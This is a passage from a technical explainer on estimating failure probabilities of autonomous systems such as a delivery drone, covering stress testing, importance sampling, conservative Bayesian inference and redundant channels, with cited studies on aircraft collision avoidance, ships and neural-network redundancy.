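The covering argument can fail if the value used for L is too low, and testers rarely know the true value. The obvious estimate, the steepest change between neighbouring tests, can be too low. Suppose the clearances at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 m/s are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 metres. The steepest change is 0.1 metres per m/s, and with that value of L the five tests seem to cover the whole range. But if gusts of about 8 m/s make the drone swing in time with its own corrections, the clearance could drop to zero at 8 m/s and recover by 9. The true L would then be at least 0.6. The tests miss both the failure and the steep change around it because none was run between 7 and 9 m/s.

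*DRYVR* (2017) describes how to learn a discrepancy function from simulations of a black-box system, using a method from statistical learning theory. The learned function is probably right for most pairs of runs, so the result is a statistical claim rather than a proof. A company can instead derive a safe value of L from physical limits, such as how hard the wind can push a drone of known weight. Such values tend to be high, and doubling L halves the permitted r, which multiplies the number of tests by 2ᵈ.

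A small change in the model can reverse a verification result. In the competition, three tools proved that a neural network updating its command every 0.05 seconds would bring a pendulum into a required range of angles. A fourth tool modelled the same network as acting continuously and found a starting state from which it failed.

The choice of disturbances can also change whether a system is found safe. In another benchmark, a collision-avoidance system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot then chooses an acceleration from a permitted range. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that no near mid-air collision would occur if the pilot always chose the middle of the range, but both found a violation if the pilot always made the worst permitted choice.

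Software often contains sharp switches, which break the assumption of gradual change. Suppose the drone abandons a landing whenever it measures a gust above 8 m/s. At 7.99 m/s it lands normally, but at 8.01 m/s it climbs away and may hit a branch. The clearance jumps at 8 m/s, so no finite L exists. The company can apply the covering argument separately on each side of the switch, but only if it knows where the switch is and the drone measures the wind exactly.

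Mechanical contact has the same effect. The competition's gearbox model has only four continuous variables, but from some start states the gears mesh directly and from others they collide several times first. Althoff and colleagues therefore use much smaller sets of start states than the original problem did. Switches also cause problems for tubes and enlarged sets. If a tube touches a switching boundary that no real run would reach, the software has to follow a mode change that cannot happen. In a model of a spacecraft that may abort its approach at any moment in a 30-minute window, one tool generated so many trajectories that it could not finish, although three others finished in 37 to 141 seconds.

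### Using a partial proof to shorten the test

These difficulties make a complete proof unlikely for the drone, but a proof for some conditions still reduces the number of random tests needed. Suppose the company proves that the drone cannot fail in gusts below 8 m/s when the garden contains only known types of obstacle, and 90% of real landings meet those conditions. If q is the failure probability in the other 10%, the overall failure probability is 0.1 × q.

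To keep the overall failure probability below 1 in 1,000, the company only has to show that q is below 1 in 100. At 95% confidence, that takes 299 failure-free landings, drawn at random from the unproved conditions, instead of 2,995. If it runs 2,995 landings there without a failure, it can claim an overall failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence.

The saving depends on the 90% figure being accurate. If the unproved conditions make up 20% of real landings, the 299 tests support a bound of only 1 in 500. The company should also run some landings in the proved conditions, because a single failure there would show that the model behind the proof is wrong.

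Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, test a calculated safe region in this way. They start with the distances and speeds from which, according to a simple model, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. They then simulate a car that can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. From 90 km/h, the first car stops in 39 metres and the second needs 104, so some of the supposedly safe starting points lead to collisions. Sampling from the region gives an upper bound on how often these collisions happen. If the bound is low enough, engineers can use the region as it is. Otherwise, they have to recalculate it with a better model.

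## Searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

A test of 3,000 random landings will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000. The company can learn about failures this rare without running millions of landings by choosing disturbances that are more likely to cause them. Engineers can then fix the failures they find. To estimate how often a failure would happen in real use, the company also has to correct for having chosen those disturbances.

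### Searching for lower robustness

Falsification treats testing as an optimisation problem. The tester looks for the disturbance sequence that minimises the run's robustness, the margin by which the run satisfies the safety property. Each result helps the tester choose the next run, and the search succeeds as soon as the robustness falls below zero.

Suppose the drone clears a fence by 0.9 metres when a gust arrives ten seconds into the landing, and by 0.5 metres when the same gust arrives two seconds later. Both landings are successes, but a falsification search keeps the later timing and varies something else, such as the gust's direction.

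A search that accepts only changes that lower robustness can get stuck. It may bring the drone to within 0.3 metres of the fence, where every small change in the wind increases the clearance, and never try the very different wind that would push the drone into a washing line. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this, including simulated annealing, which accepts a change that raises robustness by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). With β set to 5 per metre, it accepts 37% of changes that add 0.2 metres of clearance, but fewer than 1% of those that add a metre.

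Falsification works poorly when nothing looks wrong until the failure happens. For example, a landing in which rain almost caused a false lidar ground reading has the same clearance as any other landing, so clearance can't guide a search toward the failure.

### Looking for the most likely failure

Some of the failures that falsification finds hardly matter. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment, so that the vehicle cannot avoid a collision. A tester can nearly always construct a failure of this kind. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances one step at a time and receives

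- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s;
- a fixed reward at the end if the run is a failure;
- a penalty at the end if it is not, equal to the distance by which the run missed being a failure.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one earns the highest total. Suppose one crash requires three gusts that each have a 1 in 100 chance, and another requires two such gusts. The gusts contribute −13.8 to the first total and −9.2 to the second, so the second crash earns the higher total even if the first is much more violent. The reward for failing has to be large enough to outweigh these terms. Otherwise the highest-scoring run will be an ordinary safe landing.

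The search returns one sequence of disturbances and its probability density. This density is not the failure probability, because thousands of slightly different gusts may end in the same crash and the failure probability includes them all. Lee and colleagues report densities as low as 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for individual failures, which are useful only for ranking failures by likelihood.

### Near collisions between simulated aircraft

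Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A run failed if it ended in a near mid-air collision, as defined by the earlier formula for two aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program, so the team could not read its internal state and instead controlled each encounter through the simulator's random seeds. By replaying the same seeds, the search could return to a promising point in an encounter and try a different continuation.

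For the two-aircraft tests, the team drew 100 starting positions from a model based on American radar data, favouring positions likely to lead to a conflict. Each search made 2,000 attempts of up to 50 simulated seconds. The agent chose how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed ACAS X, responding five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones.

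The searches found a near collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft converging on one point, the searches found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions.

Most of the failures had several causes. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so that pilot began climbing when already below the other aircraft. Many required maneuvers so aggressive that real pilots would rarely fly them. A more important problem occurred with three aircraft, where each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same vertical instruction and gained no separation. The developers already knew about this and were working on it.

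The 18% is the share of searches that succeeded, and it gives little information about how often ACAS X fails. A separate random simulation of nearly six million encounters, using a later version of the software, gave a failure probability of about 1.7 in 10,000.

The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and they found such encounters from 10 positions. When they searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found them from 22. A company could search a software update this way for failures that the old version did not have.

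### What a search that finds nothing shows

For the other 82 two-aircraft starting positions, Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed one. To estimate how likely a missed failure is, an assessor needs the probability that the search would find a failure if one existed. Suppose the assessor initially thinks there is a 50% probability that a drone has a certain kind of fault. If the search detects such faults 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 9%. If it detects them only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

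The 9% is the probability that a fault exists, not how often it would cause a failure. The number of runs does not give that frequency either. A search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so 100,000 search runs without a failure are not equivalent to 100,000 random landings without one.

The company can estimate the search's detection rate by planting faults in copies of the software. If the search finds all 50 planted faults, its detection rate is at least 94%, at 95% confidence, but only for faults of that kind.

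The detection rate can also change when the software changes. Sitorus and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents to steer two ships into the path of a third, whose collision-avoidance software was under test. The agents could give each of the two ships up to five new waypoints. The team compared three learning algorithms by training each five times on the same 100 traffic situations, then counting the situations in which it caused a collision.

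| Algorithm | Average | Range over five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO, which remembers earlier observations | 66.8% | 64% to 69% |
| PPO, the same algorithm without memory | 65.2% | 58% to 71% |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43% to 57% |

The algorithm that performed worst on average found a collision that the other two missed. In that situation the ship under test was much faster than its attackers, and they could intercept it only by turning sharply. A tester who had used only one of the other two algorithms might have concluded that no collision was possible. In two further situations none of the three found a collision, which Sitorus and colleagues attribute to ship speeds and positions that made interception infeasible. A search could therefore find nothing either because the algorithm missed a collision or because none was feasible, and only further analysis of each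 situation could determine which.

The team then changed the avoidance software so that the ship turned to port instead of starboard. An agent trained on the old version caused collisions in 68% of situations with that version but only 19% with the new one, which made the new software look much safer. After retraining on the new software, the agent caused collisions in 55% of situations. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from testing the new software with an agent trained against the old one. A company that reuses an old search on each software update could overestimate safety in the same way.

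### The risk left after directed and random tests

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to compare directed tests, whose conditions the tester chooses, with random tests from the operational profile. The system has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in each random test. If any test fails, engineers remove the fault and introduce no new one. Let d be the probability that a directed test reveals the fault. The expected failure probability after t tests and any repair is

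q(1 − q)ᵗ for random tests

q(1 − d)ᵗ for directed tests

Directed testing leaves less risk than the same number of random tests only if d, the chance that a directed test exposes the fault, is greater than q, the chance that a random test does. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 random tests, the expected failure probability is about 1 in 20,000. If d is 1 in 100, about 300 directed tests reduce it to the same level. If the tester's idea of a difficult landing is wrong and d is only 1 in 10,000, 3,000 directed tests leave an expected failure probability of about 1 in 1,350.

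In Zhao and colleagues' example of random testing outperforming directed testing, the tester divides the conditions into n types and tests each equally often. The fault affects only one type, so only 1/n of the directed tests can reveal it. Random testing does better if that type makes up more than 1/n of real use. In the earlier example with 100 types of landing, when the faulty type made up 40% of real landings, 3,000 evenly spread tests would leave an expected failure probability of about 1 in 340, compared with 1 in 40 million after 3,000 random tests. When the faulty type was rare, the evenly spread tests did better.

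For random tests, q(1 − q)ᵗ is never more than about 1/(2.7t), whatever the value of q, because random tests soon reveal a fault that causes frequent failures, and a fault they miss probably seldom causes failures. For 3,000 tests, the maximum is about 1 in 8,200. Directed tests have no such limit, because d can be zero even for a fault that causes failures every day.

To benefit from both methods, the company should search for failures first, repair them, freeze the software and then run the random test. If it searches and makes repairs afterwards, the random test results will apply to a version it no longer intends to fly.

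### Correcting for the choice of disturbances

Estimating a failure probability from random simulations gives a relative error of about one over the square root of the number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ, this takes 10^(r+2) runs (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*). If one landing in a million fails, the estimate requires 100 million simulated landings. At 2 seconds each, these would take a single computer more than six years.

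Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate. Suppose the drone fails only in strong gusts, which occur in 1% of landings, and fails in 1 in 1,000 of those. The failure probability is 1 in 100,000, so 100 failures would take about 10 million random landings. If every test landing has a strong gust, 100 failures take about 100,000 landings. Gusts are then 100 times as common in the test as in reality, so the company counts each failure as 0.01 of a failure. The estimate is 100 × 0.01/100,000, or 1 in 100,000.

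In general, let p(x) be the density of disturbance x in real use and g(x) its density in the test. Each run has a weight w(x) = p(x)/g(x), and the estimate from N runs is

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × 1{run i fails}

To see that this is right on average, multiply each possible result by its density in the test and integrate:

∫ (p(x)/g(x)) × 1{x fails} × g(x) dx = ∫ p(x) × 1{x fails} dx = P(fail)

The two g(x) terms cancel, provided g(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur in real use. If the drone could also fail in calm air, testing only in gusts would miss those failures.

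The variance of the estimate is

Var(P̂) = (1/N) × (E[w(x)² × 1{x fails}] − P(fail)²)

where E is the average over disturbances drawn from g. (The version in Corso and colleagues' survey divides by the test density once where it should divide by its square.) Because the weights enter as squares, a few failures with very large weights can make the estimate unreliable.

The best possible choice of g is

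g*(x) = p(x) × 1{x fails} / P(fail)

Under this distribution every run fails and every weight equals P(fail), so the variance is zero and a single run gives P(fail) exactly. But to construct g*, the company would already need to know P(fail) and every disturbance that causes a failure.

Practical methods therefore approximate g*. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of tests, selects those with the lowest robustness, typically 1% to 20% of the batch, and fits a new distribution to them using their importance weights. It draws the next batch from that distribution and repeats until failures are common.

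### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of commoner ones. To reach a probability of one in a million, it can use six levels of decreasing robustness, each of which a run passes with probability one in ten, given that it passed the level before:

P(fail) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

For the drone, the procedure would be:

1. Run 1,000 random landings and rank them by robustness. The robustness that separates the lowest 100 from the rest is the first level.
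2. Discard the other 900 and copy the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change the disturbances in each copy slightly at random, using a rule that keeps them in realistic proportions. Reject any change that takes the landing back above the level.
4. Rank the new landings, set the next level and repeat until the level reaches zero, below which a landing is a failure.

If the landings at each level were independent, 1,000 per level would give a relative error of about 23%, and 5,400 per level would reduce it to 10%. But copies of the same landing resemble one another, so each needs several random changes, and every change takes another run. With ten changes per copy, the company would need about 275,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain random simulation.

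These savings depend on dangerous landings having low robustness at every earlier level. Landings that nearly trigger a false lidar reading look ordinary until the propellers stop, so the procedure would discard about 90% of them at the first level, as it would with other ordinary landings, and it would not favour those that remained.

### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied similar ideas to road traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, training simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the vehicle under test. Most driving is uneventful, so an ordinary learning algorithm has little to learn from. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the team removed the long periods when other road users behave as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such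 as another driver running a red light.

The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. A reduction of that size would cut the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The team also tested a real car on motorway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic.

This large a reduction in testing cannot apply equally to every kind of crash, because the trained drivers only make dangerous encounters with other vehicles more common. Testers would still see crashes that involve no other driver about as rarely as in ordinary driving, such as when the car misreads a bend and leaves an empty road. The correction also requires accurate data on how often real drivers make each dangerous manoeuvre. If they run red lights at twice the recorded rate, the estimated rate of the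 resulting crashes will be half the true rate.

### A precise estimate that is ten times too low

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate when a system fails in more than one way. Suppose the drone fails when a strong crosswind coincides with a wet lidar, which happens in one landing in a million, and when a low sun hides a cable, which happens in nine landings in a million. The total failure probability is then ten in a million.

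The company's search finds the crosswind failures first, and the company builds its test distribution around them. Of 10,000 test landings, half have the fatal combination of crosswind and wet lidar, and half are harmless. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 in a million, so 5,000 failures in 10,000 landings give an estimate of one in a million. That estimate is ten times too low, even though its standard error is only 1% of its value.

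Corso and colleagues say that testers can recognise a poor test distribution by large weights or, equivalently, by an effective sample size much smaller than the number of runs. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of runs if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. Testers can also check that the weights of all runs average about 1, as they should in theory. In this example none of these checks reveals the problem, if the harmless landings are otherwise in realistic proportions:

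| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | Large compared with the estimate | 1% of the estimate |
| Weights of the failures | A few far larger than the rest | All equal |
| Effective sample size | A small fraction of the runs | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Average weight of all runs | Far from 1 | 1, give or take 1% |

The checks use only the landings that took place, none of which involved a cable in low sun. Leaving out the cable landings lowers the expected average weight by nine millionths, far too little to notice.

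The estimate may still be right on average. Suppose each test landing has a 1 in 100 million chance of meeting a hidden cable in low sun. Only one study in 10,000 would include such a landing. The landing would have a weight of 900, so that study would report a failure probability of 9%. Almost all the other studies would report one in a million. The average across all the studies would be correct, but the company runs only one study.

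The best defence is to look for failures in different ways before choosing the test distribution. The company can start searches from different conditions and use more than one algorithm, since the ship experiments showed that one algorithm can find failures that another misses. Corso and colleagues also describe using earlier, less safe versions of a system, which fail more often but in related ways. The company would have learned of the second kind of failure by testing an older drone that often hit cables. Neither approach can rule out a third kind that all the searches missed.

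### Bounds that allow for failures nobody found

Another precaution is to draw some of the test landings from the operational profile. Dietrich and colleagues (2026) did this when certifying safe regions. They drew a fraction a of their runs from a region where a statistical model predicted failures, and the rest from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − a). With half the runs from each source, the largest possible weight is 2, so a single unexpected failure can no longer produce an estimate of 9%.

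The cap on the weights also allows them to calculate an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs. With confidence 1 − β,

P(fail) ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. The second term is small when the weighted results vary little. The third allows for failures that the test may have missed altogether.

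In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a range of heights, and its true failure probability was about 1.37%. With a million runs and a β of one in a million, the weighted method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for random sampling. The predicted failure region missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because 85% of the runs came from the ordinary distribution. In the team's car-braking example, where the true probability was 0.845%, the weighted bound also approached the true value faster than the random-sampling bound.

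Both systems failed about once in 100 runs, so a million random runs would include thousands of failures anyway. The bound is much less useful for rare failures. In the drone example, with half of the 10,000 landings drawn from the operational profile and a β of 5%, the estimate would usually still be one in a million, but the upper bound would be about 1 in 580. This bound is valid, unlike the 1% standard error, and nearly all of it comes from the third term. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 1.7 million landings, compared with about 300,000 under the zero-failure formula.

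Directing the tests toward failures does not help the company prove more from a clean record either. If a search had chosen half of its 3,000 landings and none had failed, the 1,500 random landings would support an upper bound on the failure probability of only 1 in 500. The search landings could tighten that bound only if the company knew how likely they were to reveal a failure. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed when the tester already knows roughly where all the important failures are, but the weighted results alone cannot show that none were missed.

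In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose what they call a relaxed efficiency certificate. An ordinary efficiency certificate guarantees that an estimate is close to the true probability with a practical number of runs. The relaxed version guarantees only that the estimate is unlikely to be much too low, which is the more dangerous error. They train a neural network to enclose all the failures in a slightly larger set, find the most likely points in each part of that set and sample around them. The estimate is then an upper bound on the failure probability, provided the set contains every failure.

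One way to justify the enclosing set is to assume that a stronger disturbance is never safer than a weaker one. For example, if the drone lands safely in a gust of 9 m/s, it must also land safely in weaker gusts from the same direction. The drone that swings in time with its own corrections violates this assumption, because it fails at 8 m/s but lands safely at 9 m/s.

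## Adding evidence from design, analysis and earlier systems

A fleet that makes 3,000 landings a day needs a failure threshold of about 1 in 11 million landings to average only one failure in ten years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets this threshold takes about 33 million landings without a failure, or 30 years of flying by the whole fleet. Simulators could run that many landings in hours, but the result would mean little unless the simulators accurately reproduced very rare causes of failure. For thresholds this strict, the assessor needs other evidence as well.

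The company may have evidence of safety besides its trial results. It may have proved that one part of the software never commands a descent faster than 2 metres per second. The drone may carry a simple backup that can abort a landing when the main software fails to. The developers may have built earlier drones by the same methods, and those drones may have flown for years without a failure. The zero-failure formula can't use this evidence because its only inputs are counts of trials and failures. A Bayesian assessor can include it in the prior, but has to avoid claiming more than the evidence supports.

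### Conservative Bayesian inference

A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors know enough to specify one, and standard choices such as the uniform and Jeffreys priors add assumptions that nobody has justified. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts instead from one statement that an assessor might be able to defend, such as 90% confidence that the drone fails in no more than 1 landing in 10,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable result after the test.

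Let ε be the developers' target (1 in 10,000), θ the prior confidence that the drone meets it (90%), and p the bound the company wants to demonstrate (1 in 1,000). A drone with failure probability x completes n landings without a failure with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The least favourable prior follows in two steps:

1. The 90% has to lie between 0 and ε. The worst place for it is ε itself, because a drone at ε is less likely to produce a clean record than any better drone, so the record supports it least.
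2. The other 10% has to lie above ε. Anywhere up to p it would count in the drone's favour, and far above p a clean record would soon rule it out. The worst place is therefore just above p.

Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest possible confidence that the failure probability is at most p:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With these values, the confidence reaches 99% after 2,663 clean landings, compared with 4,603 in the zero-failure test. The number depends heavily on θ:

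| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Clean landings for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 7,543 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,103 |
| 75% | 2,050 | 3,883 |
| 90% | 830 | 2,663 |
| 95% | 0 | 1,834 |
| Zero-failure test, no prior | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The method shortens the test only if the assessor starts out roughly 60% confident or more. Zhao, Robu and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated that supporting one safety claim would take 275 million miles without a death. For the same claim, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

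The 99% from the zero-failure test means only that an unacceptable drone would pass at most 1% of the time, whereas the Bayesian 99% is the probability that this particular drone is acceptable, which is correct only if θ is correct. In the earlier example of an authority testing 1,000 landing systems, 10% of all the systems were good, compared with 62% of those that passed. Setting θ to 10% in the formula gives the same 62% after 2,995 landings without a failure.

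No amount of testing can support a bound below ε, because the assessor has not specified how the 90% is distributed below that point. A failure during the test also lowers confidence far more than it does in the classical calculation. The worst case then puts the 90% at the lowest failure probability the assessor considers possible, since an almost perfect drone would hardly ever fail. Suppose hardware breakdowns make a failure probability below 1 in a million impossible. After 3,000 clean landings the confidence is 99.3%, but if one of the 3,000 fails it is only 15%. Getting back to 95% takes about 7,660 landings in total, compared with 4,742 in a classical test that allows one failure.

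### What the remaining doubt can cost

Engineers often replace an uncertain claim about a failure probability with a more conservative figure, then treat that figure as certain. For example, they may be fairly sure that a subsystem fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but enter 1 in 1,000 in the calculation for the whole plant. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, examines whether this is ever justified.

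Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

For 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the bound. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, so a stricter bound barely helps. With 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in a million, the chance of failure could still be 1%. To justify using 1 in 1,000 in the plant calculation based on a claim of 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in that claim.

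A few successful demands reduce this worst case sharply, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor starts with 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in 2,000, and 50 demands without a failure reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand from 1.05% to 0.057%. For the drone, with 90% prior confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000, the worst case falls from 1 in 10 before testing to about 1 in 8,700 after 2,663 landings without a failure. An engineer who uses someone else's confidence statement therefore needs the test record behind it, and without that record has to allow for the possibility that, if the bound is wrong, the system always fails.

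The least favourable prior also depends on the question, so an assessor who wants a cautious answer has to find the worst case for each question separately. The prior that gave the least confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or less put the doubtful 10% just above that value. Under that prior, the untested drone's chance of failing its next landing is only about 1 in 5,300, although the true worst case is 1 in 10.

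### Claiming that a program is perfect

If a system must never fail in its lifetime, the failure probability it needs depends on how many times it will be used. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, point out that 99% confidence of surviving 100 demands requires a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand. Surviving 10,000 demands with the same confidence requires about 1 in a million. But an assessor who is 99% confident that the system is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, can be 99% confident that it will survive any number of demands.

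A claim that software is perfect can be easier to support than a claim that its failure rate is one in a billion, even though it sounds bolder. Anyone claiming the one-in-a-billion rate accepts that the software probably contains faults and must then show that they almost never matter, which is difficult. A claim of perfection can be supported by a formal proof together with a design so simple that the developers had a real chance of getting everything right. In their 2018 article, Zhao and colleagues argue that the development rules for aircraft software make more sense as a way of gathering evidence for possible perfection than as a way of reaching a particular failure rate.

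The idea also lets an assessor justify a failure probability below ε. In Bishop and colleagues' calculations, an assessor who gives any prior probability to perfection becomes steadily more confident of it as the system handles more demands without failing, though a single failure proves that the system is not perfect. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in perfection can eventually justify a failure probability ten times lower than the original bound.

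The record of earlier products can inform the prior. If we treat each program as a random draw from everything the development team might have written, the probability of imperfection is the share of such programs that contain a dangerous fault. Suppose the team has written 20 similar programs and all were perfect. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of its programs could still be imperfect. Getting that figure below 1% would take 299 perfect programs, more than most teams write. In practice the evidence is weaker still, because years of operation without a failure do not prove that a program is perfect.

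### Combining a reliable channel with a possibly perfect one

A modest probability of perfection is most useful in a system with a backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this argument from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The system had a primary channel with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary channel, either of which could shut the reactor down. The original target for the software was 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the secondary channel could support a stronger claim.

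Suppose the drone has two ways to abort a dangerous landing. Channel A is complex vision software that misses 1 danger in 1,000. Channel B is a small circuit with its own ultrasonic sensor, which makes the drone climb whenever something comes within a metre. The company judges that there is a 1% chance that B has any design fault that could make it miss a danger. Littlewood and Rushby show that the probability of both channels missing the same danger is at most

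P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect. B's design determines whether it is imperfect, and this does not change from one landing to the next. Once the two probabilities are known, learning that B has a fault therefore does not make A more likely to fail in the present danger, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

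Here "perfect" has to apply to the whole channel, including its sensor. If a thin cable reflects too little sound for the sensor to detect, B is imperfect even if its circuit works as designed. If both channels used the same lidar, a false reading caused by rain could cause both to fail. A second channel can also abort safe landings, and Littlewood and Rushby analyse these unnecessary actions separately.

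Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. Zhao and colleagues' 2018 article cites a rule by Littlewood and Povyakalo for combining bounds on them, which is to multiply the bounds and add the doubts. If the company is 95% confident in each of the drone's two figures, it can be 90% confident in their product, 1 in 100,000. The remaining 10% of doubt still matters, for the reasons Bishop and colleagues give.

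### Why two failure probabilities cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels in the same way can greatly underestimate how often both fail, because some dangers may be hard for both. Suppose that 1% of dangers are hard for both channels, such as a cable against a low sun, and that each channel misses 10% of these and nothing else. Each channel then misses 1 danger in 1,000, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in a million. But both channels miss the same danger once in 10,000, a hundred times more often, even though neither channel affects the other.

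Experiments with separately written programs confirm that such coincidences are common. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. According to Butler and Finelli, the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so much more often than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence. Other researchers reached the same conclusion. Separate versions can still help, and Littlewood and Rushby cite further work by Knight and Leveson in which the average benefit was considerable. But an assessor cannot determine how much one particular pair gains from an average over many programs.

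Butler and Finelli calculated how much a voting system's estimated failure rate depends on the assumption that its software versions fail independently. In their example, three versions vote once a second, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they do not, its chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. Even a long test may not reveal that the assumption is wrong. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably include no coincident failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

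N-version programming has become topical again because language models can generate extra versions of a program with little effort. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. Programs from one model may well share mistakes, so the experimenters will have to measure how often their versions fail together.

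Neural networks show the same problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in photographs. They measured the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. It was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks trained on the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 for networks trained on different ones. Changing the network's architecture made almost no difference. If each network fails with probability q, both fail with probability

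ρq(1 − q) + q²

If two networks each miss 3% of obstacles and their errors are independent, 0.09% of obstacles will be missed by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, that share rises to 1.8%, about twenty times as many.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between two networks' errors limits the reduction in test data to a factor of about 100. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that confirming a correlation low enough for the full reduction takes roughly as much data as testing the pair directly. Training the networks to make uncorrelated errors succeeded but made each one less accurate. Showing the networks the same three-dimensional digit from different directions worked better, but not well enough to justify treating their errors as independent.

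### Ten ways to shorten a road test

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten methods of reducing test driving for driver-assistance and automated driving systems, including redundancy. They rated each method on whether engineers can calculate how much driving it saves, how robust the result is to errors in its assumptions, whether the method is ready for use, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective.

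| Method | Saving can be calculated | Validity | Readiness | Works without internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for hazardous behaviour that causes no harm | Good | Medium to good | Good | Good |
| Splitting a hazard into trigger and response | Good | Medium to good | Medium to good | Poor to good |
| Redundancy | Good | Medium | Good | Poor |
| Accepting less certainty | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
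| Sequential testing | Good | Medium | Good | Good |
| Bayesian statistics | Good | Poor to good | Poor to good | Good |
| Routes chosen for difficulty | Poor to good | Poor | Poor | Medium to good |
| Extreme value analysis | Good | Poor to good | Medium | Poor to good |
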